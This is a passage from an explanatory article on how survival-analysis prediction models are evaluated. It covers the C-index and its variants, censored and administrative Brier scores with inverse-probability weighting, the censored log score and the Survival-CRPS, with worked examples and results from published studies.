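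### Differences in real data

Blanche and colleagues fitted a Cox model to each of five medical datasets and estimated both measures for predictions of five-year risk. All values except the length of follow-up are percentages.

| Dataset | AUC at five years | Harrell's C-index, all follow-up | Weighted C-index, all follow-up | Weighted C-index, cut at five years | Longest follow-up (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
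| Liver disease | 89.2 | 81.6 | 77.1 | 83.4 | 13.1 |
| Follicular lymphoma | 64.0 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 61.3 | 31.1 |
| Breast cancer | 75.4 | 69.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 | 7.3 |
| Stroke | 75.5 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 70.2 | 11.7 |
| Kidney cancer | 81.3 | 82.2 | 67.2 | 81.2 | 17.0 |

The liver disease model scores 89.2 or 77.1, depending on which measure the researchers report. For kidney cancer, weighting alone changes the C-index from 82.2 to 67.2. These differences show that an AUC from one study and a C-index from another are not comparable, although papers sometimes call both the "c-index". They do not show that the C-index picked a wrong model in any of the datasets, since each had only one model and nobody knows the true risks.

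In the liver data, the two measures also led to different conclusions about a single predictor, blood clotting time. Its AUC at eight years was close to 50%, which suggests that it is almost useless for predicting who will have died or had a transplant by then. But its C-index stayed above 50% at every horizon from two to ten years.

### The separate problem of calibration

Like the AUC, the C-index depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so it does not measure calibration, even if hazards never cross. *The C-index illusion* (2026) notes that all variants of the C-index share this limitation.

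The C-index is improper for t-year risks in general. It is proper, but not strictly proper, when the ranking of people by hazard stays the same over time. The AUC at the horizon is proper under any pattern of hazards, but never strictly proper. Replacing the C-index with this AUC therefore prevents a wrong ranking from beating the true one, but it does not check calibration.

### Rankings that change over time

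Blanche and colleagues criticize the C-index only for predictions at a fixed horizon. They accept that it may be useful when the aim is to predict the order of events, as it might be for a hospital deciding whom to treat first. Even then, a single ranking works poorly if hazards cross, because the person at greater risk this year may be at lower risk in four years.

In 2005 Antolini and colleagues proposed a version of the concordance index that uses the whole predicted survival function. It compares two people at the time of the first event and counts the pair as correct if the person who had the event had the lower predicted probability of surviving that long. Researchers often use it for neural networks, whose predicted survival curves can cross. But *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example in which a false distribution scores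 higher than the true one.

In the surgery example, 7,000 usable pairs have one patient from each group. The true survival functions correctly rank the 4,000 pairs in which the surgery patient died first. In the other 3,000, the drug patient died first, in year five. During that year, the true survival probability is 60% for surgery patients and falls gradually from 100% to 50% for drug patients, so it is lower for drug patients only at the last 10 of the 50 drug deaths. The true survival functions therefore correctly rank only 600 of these 3,000 pairs, and 66% of all 7,000. A model that is correct about the drug but wrongly predicts that only 10% of surgery patients die scores higher. Its survival probability for surgery patients stays at 90%, so it correctly ranks the pairs for the last 40 of the 50 drug deaths. That is 2,400 of the 3,000 pairs, and 91% of all 7,000.

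Gandy and Matcham (2023), in *A Proper Concordance Index for Time-Varying Risk*, replace the survival probability with the hazard. A pair counts as correct if the person who had the event first had the higher predicted hazard at that moment. They prove that, if event and censoring times are independent given the predictors, then in the limit of unlimited data no risk score has a higher concordance than the true hazard. This holds because, of two people who are still event-free, the one with the higher hazard is more likely to have the event next. The ranking can change over time, so it can be the best one at every moment. In the surgery example, the true hazards get all 7,000 pairs right.

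The idea was tested on 100 simulated datasets of 2,000 people in two groups. The hazard was constant at 0.5 in one group and rose steadily in the other, passing 0.5 at time 0.5. Antolini's index averaged 0.53 for the true model and 0.57 for two wrong ones, and it never gave the true model the highest value. The hazard-based index gave the true model the highest value in 98 datasets, with an average of 0.57. In another simulation with crossing hazards, estimated survival curves that closely matched the truth scored 0.61 on the hazard-based index but 0.44 on all the other indices, which is worse than guessing.

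The new index is still not strictly proper. In the first simulation, the true model tied with one whose hazard for the second group was ten times too high after time 0.5, because the order of the groups was still correct. In the surgery example, the model that predicts 10% deaths after surgery also orders all 7,000 pairs correctly. The index is also harder to use with the many models that produce survival curves, because researchers must estimate hazards from those curves, and Gandy and Matcham warn that this works less well with little data. Finally, the index measures how well a model identifies who is in most danger at a given moment, whereas the AUC at the horizon measures how well it identifies who is most likely to die within five years.

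### Different definitions and software

Harrell's and Uno's concordance indices require a single risk score for each person. When a model predicts a whole survival function, researchers have to reduce each curve to one number, such as the risk at a chosen time or the average event-free time up to a limit. The choice of number can determine which model scores highest.

Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *The C-index Multiverse*, compared five models on data from 1,937 breast cancer patients. DeepHit, a neural network, ranked first under Antolini's index and last under the versions that reduce each predicted survival curve to one number. In one comparison, its Antolini index was 0.660, against 0.659 for a random survival forest and 0.632 for a Cox model. Under Uno's version, with average event-free time as the single number, DeepHit scored 0.591 and the Cox model 0.635. DeepHit's lead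 of 0.001 over the random forest is negligible given the uncertainty, but it trailed the Cox model by much more under Uno's version. Sierra and colleagues think this is probably because DeepHit's training rewards the same kind of ordering that Antolini's index measures.

Software adds further variation. Sierra and colleagues examined nine packages in the programming languages R and Python, and found that functions for what is nominally the same index can return different values:

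- The package pysurvival reports whichever is larger, the C-index or 1 minus the C-index. A model that ranks patients backwards and has a C-index of 0.30 therefore appears to have one of 0.70.
- The same package uses censoring weights without a time limit, so a handful of late events can dominate the result. Some other packages have a time limit but leave it off by default.
- In pycox, users can specify a censoring distribution, but the function for Antolini's index ignores it.
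- Packages differ in whether they count ties in event times or predictions, and in how much credit they give. The effect was negligible in the breast cancer data, which had few ties, but it could be larger for models with only a few categorical predictors.

With so many options, researchers could pick the version that favours their own model, which Sonabend and colleagues called "C-hacking" in 2022. Sierra and colleagues recommend using the same implementation for every model in a comparison and reporting exactly which one.

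Some estimators also depend on the model being evaluated. Jin and Leroux (2024), in *Comparing estimators of discriminative performance of time-to-event models*, studied methods that use the size of the predicted risks, as well as their order, to estimate A(s), the quantity that the C-index averages over time. In a test set of 500 people, adding one person with extreme predictor values raised the estimate at one time point from 0.812 to 0.999. The estimate should have fallen, because the person survived beyond that time even though the model had predicted almost no chance of it. An estimate that used only the observed order did not change.

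### Low values for good models

The C-index can also be hard to interpret when hazards are proportional and the model is correct. According to Statistics Views' *Lay abstract for Statistics in Medicine article*, Hartman and colleagues showed in 2023 that it compares many pairs of patients whose risks hardly differ. Useful models can therefore have a low C-index, and some would fall below the arbitrary minimum of 0.7 that influential guidelines suggest.

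A concordance index of 0.7 is a demanding threshold. If hazards are proportional and one patient's hazard is h times another's, the probability that the first patient has the earlier event is h/(1 + h). When the hazards differ by 10%, this probability is 0.52, so even the true ranking is barely better than a coin toss. When one hazard is twice the other, it is 0.67, still below the threshold.

In *Concordance probability as a meaningful contrast across disparate survival times*, Devlin and Heller (2020) likewise object that pairs with clinically similar survival times pull the index down. *Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models* (2026) proposes reporting concordance as a function of the difference between two patients' risk scores, which would separate pairs with similar scores from pairs with clearly different ones. But this requires a statistical model linking concordance to that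 difference, which the ordinary C-index does not need.

The C-index can also fall when a useful predictor is added to a model. In *A cautionary note on two measures of explained variation in survival analysis*, Henderson, Manevski and colleagues (2024) fitted a Cox model to 393 patients with the liver disease primary biliary cirrhosis, using their blood bilirubin levels. When they added albumin, a second blood measurement that was strongly associated with survival, the C-index fell from 0.789 to 0.771. To rule out censoring, ties and a badly specified model as causes, they simulated 1,000 datasets of 250 patients with none of these problems. Adding the second predictor lowered the C-index in 14% of the datasets, even though that predictor affected survival. This could not happen in an unlimited population, because hazards were proportional and the larger model was correct. In samples of 250,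 the gain in ranking was often small enough for chance to reverse it. Henderson and colleagues see no reason to use the C-index at all.

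## The Brier score when some outcomes are censored

Researchers can also use the Brier score to evaluate predicted five-year risks in survival data, provided they account for people whose five-year outcome is unknown. Suppose everyone in a study has a true five-year risk of 40%, with half the events at year 1 and half at year 4. Follow-up ends at year 2 for a randomly chosen half of the people and continues beyond year 5 for the rest.

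In the study, 20% of people have a recorded event at year 1, 10% have one at year 4, and 30% are known to be event-free at year 5. The other 40% left at year 2 without an event, so their later outcomes are unknown. As a result, the data include all of the year 1 events, but only half of the year 4 events and half of the people still event-free at year 5.

If we drop the 40% who left, half of the remaining people have the event, so a forecast of 50% gets the lowest Brier score, 0.25, while the true risk scores 0.26. If we instead count the leavers as event-free, only 30% of people have the event, so a forecast of 30% scores 0.21 and the true risk scores 0.22. Both methods give a wrong forecast a better score than the true risk, and more data would not fix this.

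Inverse probability of censoring weighting (IPCW) corrects this by counting each known outcome more heavily the less likely the study was to observe it. Nobody had left by year 1, so those events get a weight of 1. Only half the people were followed beyond year 2, so each later outcome gets a weight of 2.

| What the study recorded | Share of people | Weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event at year 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
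| Event at year 4 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Event-free at year 5 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Left at year 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted shares add up to 1, of which events make up 0.4. The weighted Brier score of a forecast q is 0.4(1 − q)² + 0.6q², which is lowest at q = 0.4.

### Passing on the weight of people who leave

Therneau (2023) gets the same weights differently in *Brier scores and the redistribute-to-the-right algorithm*. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and when someone's follow-up ends, their weight is split equally among the people still under observation. In the example, as many people leave at year 2 as stay, so everyone who stays ends up with a weight of 2.

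Therneau's example has ten people. Six have events, at times 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, and four leave, at times 2, 4, 4 and 5. The first person to leave gives 1/7 to each of the seven people with longer times, raising their weights to 8/7. The two who leave at time 4 split their weight among the four who remain, raising them to 12/7. The person who leaves at time 5 splits their weight between the last two people, who end with 18/7 each. For a horizon of 6, the four people with events have a total weight of 1 + 1 + 8/7 + 12/7 = 34/7. Dividing by 10 gives a risk of 34/70, or about 49%, which equals the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

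One person has an event at time 2 and another is censored at the same time. By convention the event comes first, so its weight is 1. Code that calculates the weight just after time 2 gives the event a weight of 8/7, which Therneau describes as a common error.

### The formula and its expected value

Graf and colleagues introduced the censored Brier score in 1999. Let q be a person's predicted risk at horizon h, let U be the time at which the event or censoring ended their record, and let G(u) be the probability that follow-up would last at least until time u. The person contributes

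- (1 − q)² / G(U) if the study recorded an event by h
- q² / G(h) if the person was under observation and event-free at h
- 0 if follow-up ended before h without an event.

The score is the average of these contributions over everyone, including the people who contribute 0.

To find the expected contribution, take a person whose event time T has density f and whose true risk is p, the integral of f from 0 to h. If the event happens at time u, the study records it only if follow-up lasts until u. We assume independent censoring, so the probability of that is G(u) whatever the person's prognosis. The expected contribution from events is therefore

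(1 − q)² ∫₀ʰ f(u) × G(u) / G(u) du = (1 − q)² p

The G(u) in the numerator is the true probability of remaining under observation, and the one in the denominator is the probability used in the weights. They cancel only if the censoring model is correct.

The person is event-free at h with probability 1 − p, and the study observes this with probability G(h). The expected contribution from event-free people is

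q² × (1 − p) × G(h) / G(h) = q²(1 − p)

This step requires G(h) to be above zero, meaning everyone must have had some chance of being followed to the horizon. G never rises with time, so it is then also above zero at every earlier time.

The two parts add up to p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², the expected Brier score without censoring, which is lowest only when the predicted risk q equals the true risk p. The censored Brier score is therefore strictly proper for the risk at h under these three assumptions. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* that it can still fail to be strictly proper when follow-up is short, but the derivation needs no follow-up beyond h.

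The derivation holds whether or not the prediction is right. Graf and colleagues stress this because a score for comparing models has to work for wrong models too. The weights also work, under the same assumptions, for other scores of a yes-or-no outcome, such as the log score at a fixed horizon.

### The integrated Brier score

A survival model predicts a risk for every horizon, and its censored Brier score can be calculated at each. The integrated Brier score averages these values up to a limit m:

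integrated Brier score = (1/m) ∫₀ᵐ BS(t) dt

where BS(t) is the censored Brier score at horizon t. Some authors leave out the division by m. In that version, with no censoring and no upper limit, it is the CRPS.

The integrated score does not depend on a model's predictions for times after m. In the opening example, the true risk is 0 before year 1, 20% from year 1 to year 4 and 40% from then on, so a perfect model has expected Brier scores of 0, 0.16 and 0.24 in those three periods. Its integrated score is 0.08 if the limit is two years, 0.12 if it is four and 0.144 if it is five. Integrated scores from studies with different limits are therefore not comparable. With a limit of four years, a model that missed every event at year 4 would have the same integrated score as the perfect model.

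A later time limit tests more of the survival function but includes times when few people remain under observation and the weights are very large. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* describes the largest recorded time as the typical limit, and *Model Fit for Survival Data*, a manual page for the R package ipred, gives the full range of recorded times as the default. Zobolas and colleagues suggest stopping earlier, such as at the 80th percentile of follow-up. If the clinical question has a natural time horizon, that horizon seems a better limit than either of these, provided enough people were followed that long.

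### One censoring curve for two kinds of people

Researchers usually estimate G with a Kaplan–Meier curve that treats censoring as the event. This gives everyone the same G, even if some kinds of people leave the study earlier than others.

Suppose the population in the opening example consists of two groups of equal size. Everyone still has a true five-year risk of 40%, with events at years 1 and 4. Follow-up lasts to year 5 for only 20% of group A, who live far from the hospital, but for 80% of group B, who live nearby. The others leave at year 2. Overall, half the people remain after year 2, so the Kaplan–Meier curve gives every later outcome a weight of 2.

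| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted share with an event at year 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Weighted share with an event at year 4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Weighted share event-free at year 5 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Forecast with the lowest expected score | 54% | 35% |
| True risk | 40% | 40% |

Later outcomes count too little in group A and too much in group B. Since most people who reach year 5 are event-free, this makes group A look riskier than it is and group B look safer. A model that predicts 54% for group A and 35% for group B has an expected censored score of 0.233, compared with 0.240 for the true risks. Without censoring, it would score 0.251. The weighting therefore gives a better score to a model that predicts different risks for two groups whose travel distances differ but whose true risks are the same.

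In the derivation, G(u) no longer cancels. For a person with predictor values x, the expected score is

(1 − q)² ∫₀ʰ f(u|x) × G(u|x)/G(u) du + q²(1 − p) × G(h|x)/G(h)

where G(u|x) is the probability of still being under observation for people like this one. The ratios equal 1 only if censoring does not depend on x.

Independence between event and censoring times in the population as a whole does not guarantee that the score is proper. In this example the times are independent, because the two groups have the same distribution of event times, yet a wrong model scores better than the true one. Zobolas and colleagues study propriety under this assumption and allow predictions to depend on covariates, so the example applies to their setting.

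*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* reports a simulation of the same kind with a million people. Event times had a mean of 10 in both groups. One group was never censored, while censoring times in the other had a mean of 1. The false model was right about the uncensored group but predicted a mean event time of 4 for the censored group. It still had a better (lower) censored Brier score at time 4 than the true model, 0.204 against 0.220, and a slightly better integrated score, 0.031 against 0.032. According to the paper's appendix, 10% of people were in the uncensored group, but the scores at time 4 are much closer to what two equal groups would give.

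### Modelling the censoring

Gerds and Schumacher fixed this in 2006 by replacing the single curve with a regression model that uses each person's covariates to predict their chance of remaining under observation. They showed that the estimated score then approaches the correct value as the sample grows, even if event and censoring times are independent only among people with the same covariates. In the two-group example, later outcomes get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 in group A and 1/0.8 = 1.25 in group B. The weighted share with an event is then 0.4 in both groups.

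Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Among 1,000 people in group A, 200 have a weight of 1, 160 have a weight of 5 and the rest have a weight of 0. By a standard approximation, they give about as much precision as 240 people with equal weights. The 1,000 people in group B give about as much as 830.

The censoring model also has to be right. To score a regression model for events, researchers must first choose one for censoring, which raises the same problem of how to tell which model is best. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* gives this circularity as the reason people often stay with Kaplan–Meier. No model of the recorded covariates can correct the weights for dependent censoring.

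Flexible censoring models can produce tiny probabilities and therefore very large weights. Kvamme and Borgan cap the weights. With a cap of 100, for example, no one represents more than 100 people. A lower cap makes the score more stable but biases it. They also divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of people, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. The sum equals the number of people when the weights come from a Kaplan–Meier curve fitted to the test set, but not in general.

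### Training data or test data

Researchers can estimate the censoring distribution from the data used to build the model or from the data used to test it. According to Kvamme and Borgan, both Graf and colleagues and Gerds and Schumacher used the test set. Kvamme and Borgan consider this reasonable for simple methods such as Kaplan–Meier or Cox regression. A neural network fitted to the test set would probably overfit, and they found no established practice to follow, so they fit their censoring models to the training set and check them on a separate validation set. Among Python packages, scikit-survival's *sksurv.metrics.brier_score* fits a Kaplan–Meier curve to the training data, and torchsurv's documentation also recommends using the training data.

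When researchers split one dataset at random, the weights can reasonably come from either part, because censoring works the same way in both and the training part is usually larger. In external validation, where the test patients come from another hospital or period, the weights should come from the test data, because the G that has to cancel in the derivation is the one that governed follow-up there. Suppose half the training patients left at year 2 but only a fifth of the test patients did. Weights from the training data would then cause the same error across the whole test set that the single curve caused in group B, and a forecast of 35% would score better than the true 40%.

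It also helps to check that the software applies weights, because the default estimate in torchsurv does not. In the opening example, that estimate would make 50% the best forecast. The example code in Therneau's guide has a different mistake. It scores four-year predictions for 2,982 breast cancer patients in Rotterdam against whether each patient relapsed or died at any time during follow-up. In that code, predicting the overall four-year risk for everyone gets a score of 0.282. A forecast of the overall event rate cannot have a Brier score above 0.25, so a higher reference score means there is a mistake.

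### When the predictors reveal the closing date

Censoring is administrative when follow-up ends only because the study closes. We then know when each person's follow-up would have ended, even for people who had the event first. Kvamme and Borgan show that the weighted score can fail under this kind of censoring, even though it seems the easiest to handle.

Researchers noticed the problem while predicting when customers would cancel their subscriptions to KKBox, a music streaming service. The data ended on 29 January 2017, so customers who joined later had shorter follow-up. The researchers compared two neural networks. The first used the censored customers properly. The second was a set of yes-or-no classifiers, one for each horizon, trained without the customers censored before that horizon. Leaving those customers out exaggerates the risk, increasingly so at longer horizons. Yet with Kaplan–Meier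 weights, the classifiers had better Brier scores than the first network at the longer horizons. With weights from a neural network for censoring, the classifiers scored worse than the first network at most horizons but still better at the longest.

This happens because the assumption that G(h) is above zero fails for some customers. Suppose the horizon is 200 days and a customer joined 100 days before the closing date. If the predictors reveal the joining date, the probability of following this customer for 200 days is zero. The study can record a cancellation in the first 100 days, but it can never record that the customer stayed for 200. The customer's expected contribution to the score is (1 − q)² multiplied by the probability of a recorded cancellation, so it is lowest when q is 100%. The best forecast under the score is therefore the true risk for customers with long enough follow-up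 and 100% for everyone else. Classifiers that drop censored people learn to predict this, because every recent customer left in their training data has cancelled.

The problem can arise even when the predictors don't include a date. In the published version of their paper, Kvamme and Borgan note that it may arise whenever the predictors' distribution changes over calendar time. In medicine, *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that images and health records carry traces of when they were made, such as the type of scanner or the style of documentation. A flexible model can pick up those traces and predict how much follow-up was available instead of who will fall ill. Xu and colleagues found that this inflated the AUC at the horizon in simulations, and they saw the same behaviour in a group of mammography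 patients. They did not test the Brier score. For an n-year prediction, they propose requiring at least n years of possible follow-up after the latest record, by waiting, excluding recent records or choosing a shorter horizon. Every record then has a positive chance of being followed to the horizon, unless something other than the closing date makes that impossible.

### The administrative Brier score

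Kvamme and Borgan's administrative Brier score is the ordinary Brier score, without weights, calculated among people whose follow-up could have reached the horizon. Unlike dropping censored people, this also excludes recent entrants who had an early event. If half of the 1,000 participants in the opening example had joined late, so that their follow-up ended at year 2, the score would use only the 500 who joined early. Of those, 200 have the event, which gives the correct risk of 40%. Dropping only the censored people would keep the 100 late joiners who had an event at year 1, giving 300 events among 600 people, or 50%.

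Kvamme and Borgan tested the score on simulated people who all had the same survival function, using 10,000 of them for training. When a covariate revealed the censoring time, the classifiers learned to predict that survival would fall to zero as soon as follow-up ended. These classifiers scored better than the true survival function on the weighted score, both with Kaplan–Meier weights and with weights based on the actual censoring times. The administrative score correctly ranked the true survival function first.

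That simulation was a deliberate worst case. In a second, the censoring times depended on the covariates in a way too complicated for the classifiers to learn well, and the weighted scores ranked the models correctly unless the weights came from the true censoring times. In a third, where the censoring times were easy to predict, the classifiers again got better weighted scores than the proper survival model, and the administrative score again reversed the order. The administrative score also favoured the proper survival model in the KKBox data. The true risks there are unknown, but the result agrees with the theory about dropping censored customers. Kvamme and Borgan think such failures are unlikely with classical statistical models, which are rarely precise enough to predict an individual's censoring time.

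The administrative score requires the possible follow-up time of every person, including those who had the event. It is unsuitable when people also move away or stop attending, because nobody knows when someone who died in year 1 would otherwise have dropped out. It also evaluates the model only on people who entered the study earlier, who may differ from the patients a hospital sees today.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for unknown censoring times. In effect, it averages the administrative score over all censoring times compatible with a person's record. A person who is event-free at the horizon gets a weight of 1, and a person with an event at time u gets a weight of G(h)/G(u), the probability that follow-up would have reached the horizon given that it reached u. In the opening example, the events at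 year 1 get a weight of one half and all other known outcomes get a weight of 1, so the weighted shares are 0.1 + 0.1 with the event and 0.3 without, which again gives a risk of 40%.

This score is the censored Brier score multiplied by G(h). If G is the same for everyone, the two scores rank models in the same order. If G depends on covariates, each person's expected contribution is multiplied by their chance of being followed to the horizon. No weight can exceed 1, so a few people cannot dominate the result, but groups with short follow-up have less influence on which model scores best. Jonkers and colleagues prove that the true distribution still has the best expected score when censoring is independent given the covariates and the censoring model is correct. If no one in a group could have been followed to the horizon, every forecast for that group scores the same.

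## The censored log score and other scores for whole survival curves

To calculate a censored Brier score, researchers need weights, and to get the weights they need a model of censoring. The censored log score needs neither, and it judges a predicted survival curve at every time up to the end of follow-up. Let f̂(t) be the predicted density of event times and Ŝ(t) the predicted probability of still being event-free after time t. A person's loss is

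- −log f̂(u) if the study recorded their event at time u
- −log Ŝ(u) if their follow-up ended at time u without an event.

Choosing the model with the lowest total on the training data is maximum likelihood, as it was for the ordinary log score.

Suppose event times follow an exponential distribution with a rate of 1 per year, so that S(t) = e^(−t). Censoring times have the same distribution and are independent of event times. A model predicts an exponential distribution with rate m, which has density me^(−mt) and survival function e^(−mt). The loss is then mu − log m for an event at time u and mu for censoring at time u. The event comes first for half the people, and follow-up lasts half a year on average, so the expected score is

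m/2 − (log m)/2

Its slope is 1/2 − 1/(2m), which is zero only at the true rate, m = 1.

If we treated every censoring time as an event, everyone's loss would include −log m. The expected score would be m/2 − log m, which is lowest at m = 2, twice the true rate. Dropping the censored people would give the same wrong rate, because the average time to a recorded event is also half a year.

### Why it is strictly proper

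The proof compares the records that the study would produce if the forecast were true with the records it does produce. Assume that event and censoring times are independent among people with the same predictors. Let f and S be the true density and survival function, G(u) the probability that follow-up would last at least until u, and g the density of censoring times. A record of an event at time u has density f(u)G(u), and a record of censoring at time u has density S(u)g(u). If the forecast were true, these densities would be f̂(u)G(u) and Ŝ(u)g(u). The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of records is

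∫ f(u)G(u) log [f(u)G(u) / f̂(u)G(u)] du + ∫ S(u)g(u) log [S(u)g(u) / Ŝ(u)g(u)] du

G and g cancel inside the logarithms, which leaves

∫ f(u)G(u) log [f(u)/f̂(u)] du + ∫ S(u)g(u) log [S(u)/Ŝ(u)] du

This divergence equals the forecast's expected censored log score minus that of the truth. It is never negative, so no forecast has a better expected score than the truth. It is zero only if the two distributions of records are the same, which means f̂ must equal f wherever G is above zero. In the exponential example, the excess loss is (m − 1 − log m)/2.

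*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* proves the result by first fixing the censoring time c. The excess loss splits into two divergences. One compares the predicted and true probabilities of an event by time c, and the other compares the predicted and true timing of the events that happen by then. Take c = 1 and a predicted rate of 2. The true probability of an event in the first year is 63% and the predicted one is 86%, which adds 0.170 to the excess loss. The difference in timing adds 0.024. Neither divergence can be negative at any c, so the excess loss averaged over censoring times can't be negative either, however those times are distributed.

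### Why it needs no censoring model

The logarithm of f̂(u)G(u) is log f̂(u) + log G(u). The second term is the same for every model, so we can leave it out without changing any comparison. Squared error doesn't split into a sum like this, so the censored Brier score has to use G explicitly, and a wrong G can change the result.

The earlier example of two groups living near to and far from a hospital shows the difference. Both groups had a five-year risk of 40%, with events at years 1 and 4, but only 20% of group A stayed beyond year 2, compared with 80% of group B. Brier weights from a single Kaplan–Meier curve made 54% and 35% the best forecasts. For the log score, let a be the predicted probability of an event at year 1, and b the predicted probability of an event at year 4 among people who get that far. With probabilities in place of densities, the expected score in group A is

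−0.2 log a − 0.8 log(1 − a) − 0.04 log b − 0.12 log(1 − b)

This is lowest at a = 0.2 and b = 0.25, which gives a five-year risk of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. In group B, the last two coefficients are 0.16 and 0.48. Their ratio is the same, so the best forecast is also 40%. Neither result requires an estimate of how long people stayed in follow-up.

Lillelund and colleagues call a survival score proper only if the true survival function has the best expected score for every combination of predictor values and every censoring distribution. The censored log score meets this definition if censoring is independent given the predictors. Zobolas and colleagues assume that censoring is independent in the population as a whole, and they also find the score strictly proper when everyone eventually has the event. Neither this score nor the weighted scores are proper when censoring is dependent.

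### Survival curves without a density

The main practical difficulty is that many models don't predict a density. Random survival forests and several neural networks produce survival curves that fall in steps at fixed times and are flat in between. The density on a flat stretch is zero, so the model's loss is infinite if even one test patient has an event there.

*Survival Regression* avoids this problem by estimating the density from the slope of the curve across neighbouring steps. Suppose the predicted survival probability is 90% at year 1, 80% at year 2, 50% at year 3 and 45% at year 4, and a patient has the event at two and a half years. The slope between years 2 and 3 gives a density of 0.30 and a loss of 1.20. The slope between years 1 and 4 gives a density of 0.15 and a loss of 1.90, which is more than 50% larger for the same prediction.

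This choice can affect how models compare. *Survival Regression* introduces SuMo-net, a neural network with a smooth survival curve and therefore an exact density, and compares it with models whose curves have steps. On data from 2,232 breast cancer patients, SuMo-net had a log score of 0.391. Cox-Time, a neural network based on the Cox model, scored 0.569 when the slope was calculated across one gap between steps, 0.454 with three gaps, 0.409 with seven and 0.398 with fifteen. The main comparison used three gaps, and SuMo-net had a clear lead. With fifteen gaps, the lead was only 0.007, much smaller than the variation between test sets.

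Scores at fixed horizons avoid the problem because they use only the survival probabilities. Across many versions of SuMo-net on five datasets, the rank correlation with the censored log score was 0.85 for a weighted log score averaged over horizons, 0.69 for the integrated Brier score and 0.17 for Antolini's concordance index. So the averaged log score is a reasonable substitute, but unlike the censored log score, it requires censoring weights.

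### The Survival-CRPS

The CRPS also judges a whole distribution without needing a density. Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018), in *Countdown Regression*, adapted it to censored data because they found that the log score produced forecasts too spread out to be useful. With F̂(t) = 1 − Ŝ(t) for the predicted probability of an event by time t, their Survival-CRPS for a person whose record ends at time u is

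∫₀ᵘ F̂(t)² dt + d ∫ᵤ^∞ (1 − F̂(t))² dt

where d is 1 if the record ends in an event and 0 if it ends in censoring. The first integral penalizes probability placed before u. The second penalizes probability placed after u, and it applies only to people who had the event.

In the exponential example, the expected score is

1/2 − 2/(2 + m) + 1/(4m) + 1/(4(m + 1))

This gives 0.2083 for the true rate and 0.1952 for m = 1.5, so the Survival-CRPS is improper. The score is lowest at a rate of about 1.38, and a forecast with twice the true rate gets the same score as the true rate.

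The fault lies in the second integral. At any time t, a person who has already had a recorded event improves the score of a high F̂(t), but a person already censored adds nothing to the score. In effect, the Survival-CRPS calculates a Brier score at every t after dropping everyone censored before t. One year into the example, people with recorded events make up 76% of those whose status is known, so the best prediction under the score is 76%, although the true risk is 63%. At two years, the best prediction under the score is 96% and the true risk is 86%.

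Avati and colleagues believed that the score was proper because a CRPS that weights some times more than others is proper. *Survival Regression* points out that this result requires the weights to be fixed in advance. If everyone's follow-up would end at time c, we could fix a weight of 1 before c and 0 afterwards, and the second integral would stop at c. In the Survival-CRPS that integral continues to infinity, so the best-scoring forecast puts the event at c for everyone still event-free then. In a simulation with heavy censoring, a forecast with a mean event time of 25 scored 1.646, better than the true distribution, which had a mean of nearly 90 and scored 3.884.

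This casts doubt on the improvement that Avati and colleagues reported. They trained neural networks to predict death from the records of 3 million patients at Stanford, of whom 2.6% had a recorded date of death. With the log score, the predictions had a standard deviation that averaged 18 times the mean, and the average predicted probability of living past 120 was 75%. With the Survival-CRPS, the standard deviation averaged 0.33 times the mean, and the probability of living past 120 fell to 1.5%. That probability is plainly more believable, but a score that favours early events would also make predictions narrower. Their calibration check could not rule out this explanation, because it excluded patients after they were censored and so exaggerated the observed event rates in the same direction.

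### Filling in the missing outcomes

Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, takes another route, which is to divide each censored person between the outcomes they might have had. Suppose someone's follow-up ends at time c, before the horizon h. If F is the true distribution of event times, the probability that they have the event by the horizon is

w = (F(h) − F(c)) / (1 − F(c))

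In the exponential example, a person who leaves after six months has a 39% chance of an event by the end of the first year, so they count as 0.39 of a person with the event and 0.61 of a person without it. If their predicted risk is q, their Brier loss is w(1 − q)² + (1 − w)q², where w is 0.39 in this example.

Yanagisawa applies the idea to four scores for predictions made on a grid of times or probabilities:

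- The ranked probability score adds up Brier losses over a grid of horizons. With a very fine grid, it becomes the CRPS.
- The Brier score for several outcomes asks in which time interval the event falls, and adds the squared errors over all the intervals.
- The log score uses the predicted probability of the interval in which the event falls. For a censored person, it needs the chance that the event came in the remainder of the interval in which follow-up ended.
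- The pinball loss judges a predicted quantile, such as the time by which 30% of similar people will have had the event. At level τ, it charges τ for each year by which the event comes after the predicted quantile and 1 − τ for each year by which it comes before. Stephen Portnoy proposed the censored version in 2003, but Yanagisawa was the first to prove it proper.

All four are proper if event and censoring times are independent given the predictors, and if the weights come from the true distribution of event times. The second condition is hard to meet because we don't know that distribution, which is what the model is supposed to predict.

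When training a model, researchers can get around this problem by calculating the weights from the model's current predictions, holding them fixed while they improve the model, and then recalculating them. Suppose we start the exponential example with a rate of 2 and use the CRPS. With weights from that rate, the best forecast has a rate of 1.30. With weights from 1.30, the best forecast has a rate of 1.12, and further rounds bring the rate closer to 1.

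In Yanagisawa's experiments on three medical datasets, neural networks trained in this way did best when the loss was the log or Brier score. Networks trained with the ranked probability score or the pinball loss had worse log scores, although all four losses are proper with correct weights. Yanagisawa argues that this is because most weights in the log and Brier scores are close to 0 or 1, so errors in estimating them matter less.

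Evaluation is harder because there is no later round in which to correct the weights. Yanagisawa concludes that only the log score is suitable for evaluation. On a fine time grid, a censored person has almost no chance of an event in the rest of the interval in which they were censored, so the weight on that event is close to zero and we can ignore it. As the intervals shrink, the remaining score approaches the censored log score.

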